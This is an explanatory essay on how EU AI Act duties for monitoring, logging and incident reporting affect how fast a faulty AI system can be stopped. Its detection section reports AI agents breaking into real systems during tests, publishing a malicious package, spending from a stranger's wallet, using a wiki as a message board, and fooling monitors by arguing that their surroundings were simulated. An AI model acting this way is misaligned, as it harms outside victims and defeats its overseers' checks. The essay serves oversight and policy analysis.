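# How Legal Duties Shorten Each Stage of Stopping an AI System: Detection, Diagnosis, Decision and Actuation

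## The four stages of stopping an AI system, and what a legal duty can change

Response latency is the time between the start of a harmful fault in an artificial intelligence (AI) system and the moment the system has stopped. It matters because many faults go on doing damage until somebody ends them. A hospital tool that misreads one scan may well misread the next, and a program that sends customer records to the wrong address sends more of them every hour. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI in force since 2024, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. These are systems in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and policing, and systems that serve as safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties cover watching a system, keeping records, providing the means to switch it off, and telling the authorities. They shorten response latency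 by very different amounts, because the steps that lead to a stop rarely take equal time.

### From fault to stop

Stopping a burst water pipe in a block of flats involves the same four stages as stopping an AI system. The pipe bursts at nine in the morning, while the residents are at work. At four in the afternoon a neighbour one floor down sees a wet ceiling and rings the caretaker. That call ends *detection*, which lasts until someone able to act, or an automatic monitor, has registered that something is wrong. The caretaker needs another hour to trace the water to one pipe in one flat. That ends *diagnosis*, which lasts until people know enough about what is failing, and where, to choose a response. Cutting the supply needs the consent of the managing agent, who answers the phone after twenty minutes. *Decision* ends when a person or rule with authority orders the stop. The caretaker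 then takes ten minutes to find the valve, turn it and wait for the pipe to run dry. This is *actuation*, which ends only when the thing has stopped. For an AI system, that means all its running copies, and there may be thousands. Detection took seven of the eight and a half hours that the water ran.

The caretaker could also have got consent at four o'clock to shut the main valve, then looked for the leak afterwards. The whole building would have had no water for the evening, but water would have leaked into the flat below for an hour less.

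*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) models human oversight of AI as a similar loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Its example is a tool that reads head scans for bleeding. A radiologist notices false alarms and missed bleeds, a clinical safety officer reviews the pattern across patients, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. Some of the delay therefore comes from the handovers between these people and bodies.

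Their risk assessment step establishes how serious the problem is, while diagnosis identifies what is failing. A hospital can know that a tool is dangerous without knowing why, and that may be enough to stop it. Their model is also a loop, in which people return to monitoring after each intervention, while the four stages here run in a line. In real incidents, stages repeat and overlap, and when two stages overlap, the total time is shorter than the sum of their durations.

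### What a faster stage saves

With that simplification, total latency is

T = t(detect) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(actuate)

and the harm is the harm rate summed over that time, H = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt, where h(t) is the damage per hour at time t after the fault began. If the rate is constant, harm is just h × T.

Suppose that one stage takes a fraction p of the total, and that a law makes this stage s times faster. The stage used to take pT and now takes pT/s. Everything else still takes (1 − p)T. The new total is therefore

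T(1 − p + p/s)

Computer engineers call this expression Amdahl's law and use it to calculate the most a program can gain when only part of it runs faster. However large s becomes, the total cannot fall below T(1 − p).

In a hypothetical case, a lender's credit-scoring system begins to reject sound applicants after a data feed changes. Staff take 70 hours to notice, 24 to trace the fault, 4 to get a manager to order the stop and 2 to take the system down in every branch, so T is 100 hours. A rule that halves actuation gives 100 × (1 − 0.02 + 0.01) = 99 hours, which saves 1 hour, and even an off switch that worked instantly would save only 2. A rule that halves detection gives 100 × (1 − 0.70 + 0.35) = 65 hours, which saves 35.

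Diagnosis differs because it can happen after the system is stopped. If the lender takes the system down as soon as staff see an unexplained jump in rejections, tracing the cause still takes 24 hours, but the system is off during that time, so T falls to 76. Whether a law should require a stop before anyone knows the cause is a choice about halt criteria (conditions fixed in advance that require a stop once they are met). An early stop may be needless, and a needless halt can do harm too.

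These results depend on the assumed split of time between the stages. A firm with good automatic alarms and a slow committee would get the opposite ranking. The shares also change once a law shortens a stage. If the lender's detection time fell to one hour, the total would be 31 hours, and diagnosis, at 24 hours, would be the stage worth shortening.

The benefit of shortening a stage also depends on how the harm rate changes over time. An hour removed from any stage comes off the end of the timeline, so if damage accelerates, that hour is the most harmful one. If the lender's harm rate doubles every ten hours, halving actuation time cuts total harm by about 7%, stopping the system before diagnosis cuts it by 81%, and halving detection time cuts it by 91%. But some faults do nearly all their damage at the start. If a system publishes a confidential database in its first ten minutes, cutting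 detection from seventy hours to thirty-five doesn't reduce the harm, and neither does speeding up any later stage. Only a monitor that reacts within those minutes, or a safeguard that prevents the leak, would help.

### Who holds the duties

The AI Act divides responsibility between firms and public bodies. The definitions here come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act. A *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority; private, non-professional use does not count. One firm can be both, but in the invented case the lender is the deployer and the company that sold it the scoring system is the provider.

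The split between deployer and provider affects how long it takes to stop a system. The deployer usually notices a problem first, because its staff and customers deal with the outputs, but the provider usually knows more about how the system works internally. The deployer may therefore detect a fault while the provider, which could diagnose it, is still unaware of it.

The authority is usually a national *market surveillance authority*, the kind of body that also polices unsafe products. For some systems it is the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The AI Office alone supervises AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It also has sole charge of systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group made both the system and the model, with exceptions such as regulated products.

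### Four kinds of legal lever

Laws try to speed up these stages in four ways, and they fail differently.

A *duty to have a capability* obliges a firm to build or install a tool such as an automatic log or a stop control. It determines how short a stage could be, but it does not oblige anyone to use the tool. According to Gaube and colleagues, a person who is to intervene needs permission, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and an intervention that is workable at that moment. A stop button meets part of the last requirement.

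A *duty to act* obliges people to do something when a condition holds, for example to investigate a complaint or to suspend a system that has become dangerous. The condition is its weak point, because if the law doesn't define "dangerous", somebody has to judge whether the system is dangerous before suspending it, and that takes time.

A *deadline* limits the time between two events. An inspector must be able to date both events afterwards, and it is easy to establish when a report was sent but hard to establish when a fault began.

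A *public power to order* lets an authority command a firm to correct, restrict or remove a system. Authorities use it mostly when the firm has not acted, and they must first go through detection, diagnosis and decision themselves. The wording of the order also matters, because a *recall* reaches actuation as defined here and a *withdrawal* does not. Under the Act's definitions, a recall can include disabling copies that deployers already have, while a withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

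The table pairs each lever with each stage. The entries are types of rule, and the AI Act does not contain all of them.

| Stage | Duty to have a capability | Duty to act | Deadline | Public power to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automatic alarms; a plan for collecting data from use | Watch the system; review complaints | Little effect: the clock normally starts when this stage ends | Inspect; warn other users of the same system |
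| Diagnosis | Automatic logs | Keep the logs; investigate the fault | Report the cause by a fixed day | Order the firm to keep data and explain the system |
| Decision | Written halt criteria; a named person with authority | Suspend use once the criteria are met | Maximum time from awareness to stop | Order a stop in place of the firm's own decision |
| Actuation | A stop control that reaches every copy | Test the control; use it when ordered | Fixed period for carrying out an order | Recall; daily penalties until the firm complies |

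### The awareness clock

The deadline for detection is the weak entry in the table because legal deadlines for incidents generally run on an *awareness clock*, which starts when a firm becomes aware of an incident, not when the incident begins. For example, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority, ordinarily within fifteen days of becoming aware of them.

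In the invented case, if the provider learns of the fault when the lender does, the reporting period starts at hour 70. The report is due fifteen days (360 hours) later, at hour 430, long after the system stopped at hour 100. Shortening the limit to one day or one hour would bring the report forward but leave the first 70 hours unchanged. The Act's definition of a serious incident can delay the start further because it covers only harm that has already happened: deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A fault that has not yet caused such harm does not start the period.

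Reporting duties that begin when a firm becomes aware of a problem also give it an incentive to look less carefully, since it then owes fewer reports. Legislators can counter this by adding a duty to monitor, or by starting the reporting deadline on the day a careful firm would have noticed. The AI Act does the first in Article 72, which requires providers to collect and review experience from systems in use. The Act defines the purpose of this monitoring as identifying any need "to immediately apply any necessary corrective or preventive actions". "Immediately" applies only to the correction, and there is no time limit for finding out that one is needed.

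*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) lists early detection of risks and quick action among the aims of Article 73. A report can lead to earlier detection at other firms, though not at the provider that files it. An authority that receives the report may warn firms with the same fault, and their detection stage then ends sooner. This does not help the people harmed by the first incident.

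### When the EU duties apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the European Union's AI Act a few days before most of the Act was due to apply on 2 August 2026. It kept that general date but postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the test for whether a system is high-risk, the technical requirements (including logging and human oversight) and the main obligations of providers and deployers. These sections apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

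The legislators' stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on its decision that the standards were available. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so on the wording they have applied since 2 August 2026 and do not follow the high-risk dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, gives that date for systems in regulated products and describes the change as bringing their monitoring duty forward. Oddly, a provider would have to report an incident to the authority more than a year before it had to equip the system with the logs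 that might explain the incident.

It is less clear whether Articles 72 and 73 bind anyone yet. For high-risk systems that reached the market before Chapter III's date of application, the amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to operators only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Taken literally, this covers the whole Act except the outright prohibitions, so a stand-alone system on sale today would be exempt from both articles. A provider could also point out that Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions.

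The argument against this is that the legislators listed their exceptions one by one and left out Chapter IX, and that a court should avoid a reading that leaves two articles without effect for sixteen months. The literal reading of Article 111(2) still looks stronger to a provider deciding what to do this winter. Even the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk date.

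Legal commentary and the state of implementation support the same conclusion. The law firm Cooley left Articles 72 and 73 off its list of duties still scheduled for August 2026, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) named transparency as the main new concern for that date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in the summer that the Commission had not yet published its final guidance on Article 73, and that several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that supervise certain AI systems. The exemption for older systems is also limited for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. If such a system reached the market before Chapter III's date of application, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if its design never changes.

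## Detection: duties to monitor systems in use

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its lifetime, and Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor it where it is used. Neither article sets how often they must do so.

### What the AI Act requires

*Article 72*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires the provider to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must collect and analyse data on performance "actively and systematically", following a written plan that is part of the AI system's technical documentation. The data may come from deployers or other sources, though police forces can withhold sensitive operational data. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

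Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires monitoring that lets the provider judge whether the system still complies with the Act's technical requirements, such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person can halt or override a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which often uses aggregate data over days or weeks to prevent future harm. As Article 72 is worded, a provider could comply through systemic oversight alone.

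The deployer is closer to the fault than the provider, and Article 26(5) requires it to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the provider. Article 26(2) also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the invented case, somebody at the lender must therefore watch the credit-scoring system, but what that person checks depends largely on the provider's instructions. These must state how often the system needs maintenance, and a careful provider could include checks of the outputs as part of that maintenance. If the provider doesn't, a lender that looks at its rejection figures once a quarter has a fair argument that it has complied.

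artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* reproduces the AI Act's original wording, which required the Commission to adopt an implementing act by 2 February 2026 with a template for the monitoring plan and a list of its elements. An implementing act is binding, so the Commission could have made a review interval compulsory. The Digital Omnibus replaced it with the guidance due in September 2027, which will include a template. Guidance can recommend a monthly review or a maximum alert time, but a provider that prefers something slower can argue that its own plan is proportionate. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems also assess their own compliance before sale, so no outsider has to read the plan until an authority requests it.

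Where other laws do set intervals, they are long. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers of higher-risk devices to update a safety report at least once a year. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI required deployers to review each system for discrimination once a year, though the legislature postponed the law before it took effect. With yearly reviews, a fault that begins at a random time goes six months, on average, before the next review.

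### General-purpose models and state law in the US

Article 72 covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models as such, for example the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools with little supervision). Providers of the most capable models can instead sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which is voluntary and helps them show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter commits them to gather information on a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects once the model is on the market. Its examples of methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws) and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. The chapter sets no maximum time between a fault and an alert.

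California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring firms to monitor models they use only internally. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk from such use and send the state summaries of their assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Assessing risk every quarter is not the same as monitoring what the models do each week. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover incidents like those OpenAI's agents caused this year.

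### How long recent faults went unseen

The evidence with the clearest dates comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, two developers of general-purpose models that published accounts of their own agents' misbehaviour in 2026. Most of these faults arose in testing or training, which the AI Act largely exempts before a product reaches the market. Still, both firms were slow to detect the faults, although they know more about monitoring AI than almost any bank or hospital does.

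Anthropic found four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model was told to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The earliest of the first three cases dates from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's routine checks had missed it for about three months. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review its own records, starting on 23 July, and it identified all three cases the next day. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins.

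That review covered 141,006 runs but missed a fourth break-in, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates to January. The company found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its July search had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

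The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, so all of them had ended long before anyone found them in July. Earlier detection might still have prevented repeats, because four of the seven runs attacked the same company. In another run, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. PyPI's automatic security removed the package after about an hour, months before Anthropic knew it had existed.

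*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Four that it added that month all took place in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one of the four, a model found cryptocurrency wallet details that nobody had given it and made a payment from the wallet. In another case, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, and outsiders noticed before OpenAI did. SiliconANGLE dates the first successful edit to 24 May. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting it, and backup pages then appeared. Visits from OpenAI's network began on 21 June, and the editing stopped a day later. Outside researchers made the case public in September.

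| Fault | Began | Found | Found by | Time unseen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | About seven months | Anthropic |
| Three more break-ins by Claude models | April 2026 onwards | 24 July 2026 | Anthropic, in a special review | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic |
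| OpenAI agents write to a German wiki | 24 May 2026 | June 2026 | A wiki moderator | One to four weeks | SiliconANGLE |
| OpenAI model spends from a stranger's wallet | 26 June 2026 | September 2026 | OpenAI | Two to three months | Forlini |

These times can't be taken as typical. The record omits faults that no one has found, as METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns, which makes detection look faster than it is. But searches of old records turn up old faults, and faults that a monitor catches within minutes seldom make the news, so detection can also look slower than it is. In one case that did make the news, an agent being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, invented online identities and pressed the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. The institute declared a security incident after its general monitoring picked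 up unusual network traffic, Scientific American reported. OpenAI's delays may be shrinking too. It has extended its monitoring to all its evaluation traffic and to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and it published its newest case, from 6 October, within ten days.

Detection is also incomplete until a signal reaches someone able to act on it. OpenAI says an internal team saw warning signs in late May that the leaders handling the Hugging Face breach in July did not know about. It has also said publicly that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning models that pursue unintended aims, largely as a research question. A finding treated as research can wait for the next publication instead of going to the security staff whose job is to intervene.

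### Why a monitoring duty can leave detection slow

Some of these firms were already monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reviewed some risky evaluations live, but for most it ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. If such a sample covered 5% of runs, the review would have a 95% chance of missing a single faulty run and about a 70% chance of missing all of seven (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). Checking every run doesn't guarantee a timely alert either. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes a monitor that works alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor raises a concern, and stopping the agent does not undo it.

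Other faults do not show up in the operator's data. A lender learns whether an applicant would have repaid only if it grants the loan. When a scoring system wrongly rejects creditworthy applicants, the lender's default figures stay level or even improve, and the rejected applicants rarely know why they were turned down. With agents, the evidence may be on someone else's server. Fortune (2026) reported that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University recorded agents requesting one campus news address tens of thousands of times. These requests left the agents' queries, and one user's access key, in a log that anyone could read.

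Then there are faults that no single case reveals. Take a small lender that normally rejects 30% of applicants, and a fault that raises the figure to 40%. Among n applicants, chance alone makes the rejected share vary with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / n). Quality controllers commonly set an alarm at three standard deviations. A rise of ten percentage points reaches that level when

3 × √(0.21 / n) = 0.10, so n ≈ 189

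At that point the alarm has about a 50% chance of going off. With 20 applications a day, the lender needs more than nine days to get there. If the fault affects only a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, and the lender tracks that group separately, getting there takes about three months.

This is the best argument for monitoring by the provider. A provider that sold the same system to fifty such lenders would receive 1,000 decisions a day and could collect 189 of them in under five hours. Pooling works only for faults in the product itself, since a broken data feed at one lender would barely change the average. Pooling also depends on data reaching the provider, which the Act only loosely requires. Article 72 covers data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26(5) requires them to inform the provider "where relevant".

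### False alarms

Suppose that one run in 10,000 is faulty, and that a monitor catches 99% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. That sounds like a good monitor. In a million runs there are 100 faulty ones, of which it flags 99. There are also 999,900 sound runs, of which it flags 9,999. Of the 10,098 alerts, 99 are real, or about one in a hundred. In general, with b for the share of runs that are faulty, c for the share of faults caught and f for the share of sound runs flagged, the share of alerts that are real is

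cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

At ten minutes an alert, one person working forty hours a week would need about 42 weeks to clear the alerts from that million runs. If alerts arrive faster than staff can clear them, real ones wait in a growing queue, which lengthens the detection stage. Catching every fault would add just one real alert, while cutting wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise the real share to 9%, so reducing false alarms matters far more here than catching more faults. Firms can also stop trusting their monitors. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some flags on flawed training environments as false positives, and those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

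A second automatic check helps a great deal. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would pass on 98 of the real alerts and 100 of the false ones, so about half the alerts that reached a person would reveal a real fault. Anthropic used two stages in its scan of 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model then read those. The scan found the same four incidents, involving seven runs in total.

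The assumption that monitors fail independently is weak. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old cases, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact missed the PyPI case, because that reasoning included an argument that the model's surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted it. A second monitor reading the same text could well make the same mistake.

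### What a stricter law could add

Legislators could set a maximum time between a fault and an alert, as EU rules on algorithmic trading do with a limit of five seconds. A similar limit is technically feasible for agents. After its July findings, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An inspector could enforce the limit without knowing when real faults occurred, because the firm can plant test faults and measure how long the alert takes. A time limit does not suit the lender's shifted rejection rate, because detecting the shift takes 189 cases regardless of the legal limit. A sensible rule would set alert times for single harmful actions and, for statistical faults, a minimum number of cases after which the firm must run the check.

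The obvious objection to monitoring duties is their cost. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built monitors for them, and some were still paused at the end of August. A hospital that buys one scheduling tool cannot do the same, and a cheap monitor that sends its staff too many alerts could leave it worse off. But Article 72 already scales the provider's duty to the risk, and legislators could place the alert limit on the provider, who can spread the cost over all its customers. OpenAI's guide describes a service that sends monitoring alerts to a customer's system, which is roughly the arrangement such a rule would need.

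Legislators could also extend monitoring to internal use, where most of the cases in the table arose. Developers might object that this burdens research, and that a model trained under a monitor may learn to evade it. Anthropic modified its training classifier to avoid rewarding such evasion. The burden objection is somewhat weaker now that both companies monitor far more of their internal activity by choice. A law would bind the developers that don't, and would still apply when a firm was in a hurry. Publication is also voluntary. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, notes that OpenAI's disclosure framework lets the company keep cases to itself.

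A way for outsiders to report problems directly to the developer would have suited the wiki case best. Anyone can already complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the AI Act, but those complaints go to a regulator and concern breaches of the Act. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats who submits reports as one of seven design decisions and counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. A developer obliged to staff a public contact point and answer within a day might have heard from the moderator weeks earlier. It would also receive many useless messages. That seems tolerable, since a person who writes in has usually seen something go wrong, and the rate of real faults among such messages should be far higher than one in 10,000. The harder problem is that a moderator who sees strange traffic has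 to know whose agents are producing it.

With all three additions, more people would read more records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the most useful data, such as an agent's reasoning or its browser history, can be sensitive. False alarms add to the exposure. In the example with one monitor, staff would open 9,999 sound runs per million, many containing a customer's private business. With the second automatic check, they would open about 100. A law could therefore require automatic screening first, restrict human reading to flagged runs and limit how long firms keep the rest. But a short limit would have deleted the January transcripts before Anthropic looked for them in August.

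## Diagnosis: duties to keep logs and make actions traceable

Diagnosis depends on records such as Anthropic's transcripts, and it takes time in two ways. Investigators wait until they have the evidence, and then they work out what it means:

t(diagnose) = t(evidence) + t(interpret)

Suppose the lender's 24 hours of diagnosis consist of 16 hours waiting for the vendor to send a record of each decision and 8 hours comparing the records until somebody spots the changed data feed. A law that made the records available at once would cut T from 100 hours to 84. The other 8 hours are harder to shorten, because a law can make a firm keep records but can't make anyone understand them. The choice of what to record still affects how long the records take to interpret, as a case at Anthropic in 2025 shows.

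If the lender stops the system before diagnosis, neither part adds to the harm, but both still determine how long the branches must assess loans by hand. Managers will order an early stop more readily if they expect manual assessment to last a day rather than a month.

### What the AI Act requires firms to record

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider with post-market monitoring, and helping the deployer monitor the system in use. These purposes do not include finding the cause of a fault, though records that serve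 the first purpose will often help.

The Act lets the provider choose which data to log, as the appliedAI Institute notes in *Record-keeping*, its guide for engineers. The exception is remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Their logs must contain the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

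Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other law, especially data protection law, may set a different period, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers. Six months would have been too short for Anthropic's January case, which came to light after about seven months. The Act's logging rules did not cover those test runs, but a bank or hospital could face the same delay. A rejected borrower may take years to learn that a scoring system treated people from one district unfairly.

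The rule also leaves a gap when the scoring system runs on the lender's own computers, because the lender then holds the logs but the vendor understands them. The Act lets authorities demand logs, but it does not oblige a deployer to send them to the provider, so the lender and the vendor have to arrange that by contract. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would help a little. It interprets the deployer's duty to inform the provider "immediately" of a serious incident as a limit of 24 hours, but that notice would not in itself give the vendor the logs.

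### The draft standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A provider that follows a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the law. The draft *AI trustworthiness framework* from CEN, the European standards body, covers logging under Article 12. CEN sent it out for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk date. ISO/IEC (2025) have drafted a companion standard that gives log entries a common structure, and its European publication is due in June 2027. Neither standard was final when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) described their progress in June 2026.

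The European draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An investigator needs more than that, because a medical tool that was already flawed when sold would pass both tests while misreading scans.

The draft's concept of an event is more useful. Events include changes in inputs, accuracy, security status and data quality, and also an expected change that does not occur. If the lender's system had missed a nightly data update, the log should show the gap, and the staff comparing records would have a date and a possible cause. The draft also addresses the retention problem. Where a foreseeable harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. But providers decide which hazardous situations to list,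 so logs of a harm that nobody foresaw need only be kept for the ordinary period.

### What an investigator of an agent would need

An agent that sends a payment to a stranger may have followed a malicious instruction hidden on a web page, misunderstood a legitimate request from its user, or changed its behaviour after an update. Each cause calls for a different response, and investigators need a different record to identify each one.

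| Record | What it would settle | Does Article 12 list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls: commands, web requests and payments, with their results | What the agent did, and to whom | No |
| Permissions held at the time | Which passwords and access keys to cancel; whether the agent exceeded its authority | No |
| Identity of the running copy, and of the person or firm it acted for | Which copies to stop | No (for remote biometric systems, only the people who verified a match) |
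| Version of the model and its surrounding software | Whether an update caused the fault; who else runs the same version | No |
| Instructions received, with their source | Whether the agent misread its user or followed somebody else | No (for remote biometric systems, only the input behind a match) |

Article 12 still indirectly requires some of these records. A provider of an agent that screens job applicants could hardly claim to record risky situations if its logs left out what the agent had done. But the provider chooses which fields to log before any incident, and an authority can challenge that choice only afterwards, when the missing data cannot be recovered. Legislators could avoid this by adding the five records to Article 12 for any high-risk system that acts through tools. The software that carries out the tool calls should write the log, since an agent that can edit its own log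 can damage it.

Even all five might not be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions miss failures in the way people and AI systems share work. A hospital's log may show that a tool flagged a scan as normal and that a doctor approved the result a second later, but not whether the doctor knew they were responsible for the final check. Firms could record who was responsible for each check and how long it took, but this would mean monitoring staff, and doctors can approve a result quickly without being careless.

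### The recorder in automated cars

Logging rules for road vehicles are much narrower. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorways while the driver attends to something else. Each car must have a recorder that stores an entry whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or a severe failure. Each entry includes the date, the time to the second and, where relevant, the reason. The software version running at the time must also be identifiable.

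An investigator can use these entries to establish whether the person or the system was driving at a given moment, by finding when the system last switched on or off. Answering this question takes minutes because the regulators knew in advance that they wanted to answer it and needed only a few kinds of entry to do so. The recorder holds no camera images, so it can't explain why a car failed to brake for a lorry.

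The answer mainly settles liability, and the crash is over by the time anyone reads the recorder. The software version is the part of the record that could shorten a stop, because the manufacturer can use it to find other cars that may have the same fault. A similar recorder for agents could show which copy of which version acted at a given moment and on whose authority, which would identify what to switch off. The first four rows of the table would provide this information.

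### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers (McAllister, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, published by Anthropic on 17 September 2025). Claude was not a high-risk system and no logging duty applied, but the case shows how long diagnosis can take even at a firm with plenty of data and skilled engineers.

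| Fault | Began | Main fix | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 4 September | 30 |
| Misconfigured servers occasionally inserted wrong text, such as Thai characters in English answers | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| A compiler fault sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration | 25 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5); 12 September (Opus 3) | 10 to 18 |

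Diagnosis took only part of that time. The routing fault touched about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and the early complaints looked like ordinary variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault much worse, and complaints jumped. Two days later it hit 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. On 12 September Anthropic's customer incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that the company had found the root causes. This was 14 days after complaints jumped and 38 days after the first fault began.

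Privacy rules caused some of the delay. Anthropic's internal controls limit engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to identify or reproduce the faults. This delay counts as waiting for evidence, but a duty to keep more logs would not have shortened it, because the engineers lacked permission to read the conversations. A rule on emergency access might have helped. It could let two senior people jointly open a small sample of affected conversations for a limited time, and require a record of who read what. Users would lose some privacy, and the privacy protection would become worthless if a firm declared an emergency every month.

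The evidence was also hard to interpret. The faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. The compiler fault changed with unrelated factors, such as whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. More logs would not have made that fault behave consistently.

But the postmortem also describes a problem that better logs could have reduced. Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its infrastructure. Suppose that 1% of normal answers and 10% of misrouted ones lead to a complaint. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall complaint rate is

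0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 10% ≈ 1.07%

Nobody would notice a rise in the complaint rate from 1% to 1.07%. But if each complaint recorded which server group produced the answer, staff could sort complaints by group and see that one group had ten times the normal rate. A logging duty can therefore shorten interpretation too, if it prescribes the fields that separate one possible cause from another. Article 12 doesn't do that. Article 13 comes a little closer, since it requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

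Some faults are hard to diagnose even with good records. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a new round of complaints to three changes in its coding tool. One change, made on 26 March, was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour, but it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the fault in its internal tests. It released a fix on 10 April.

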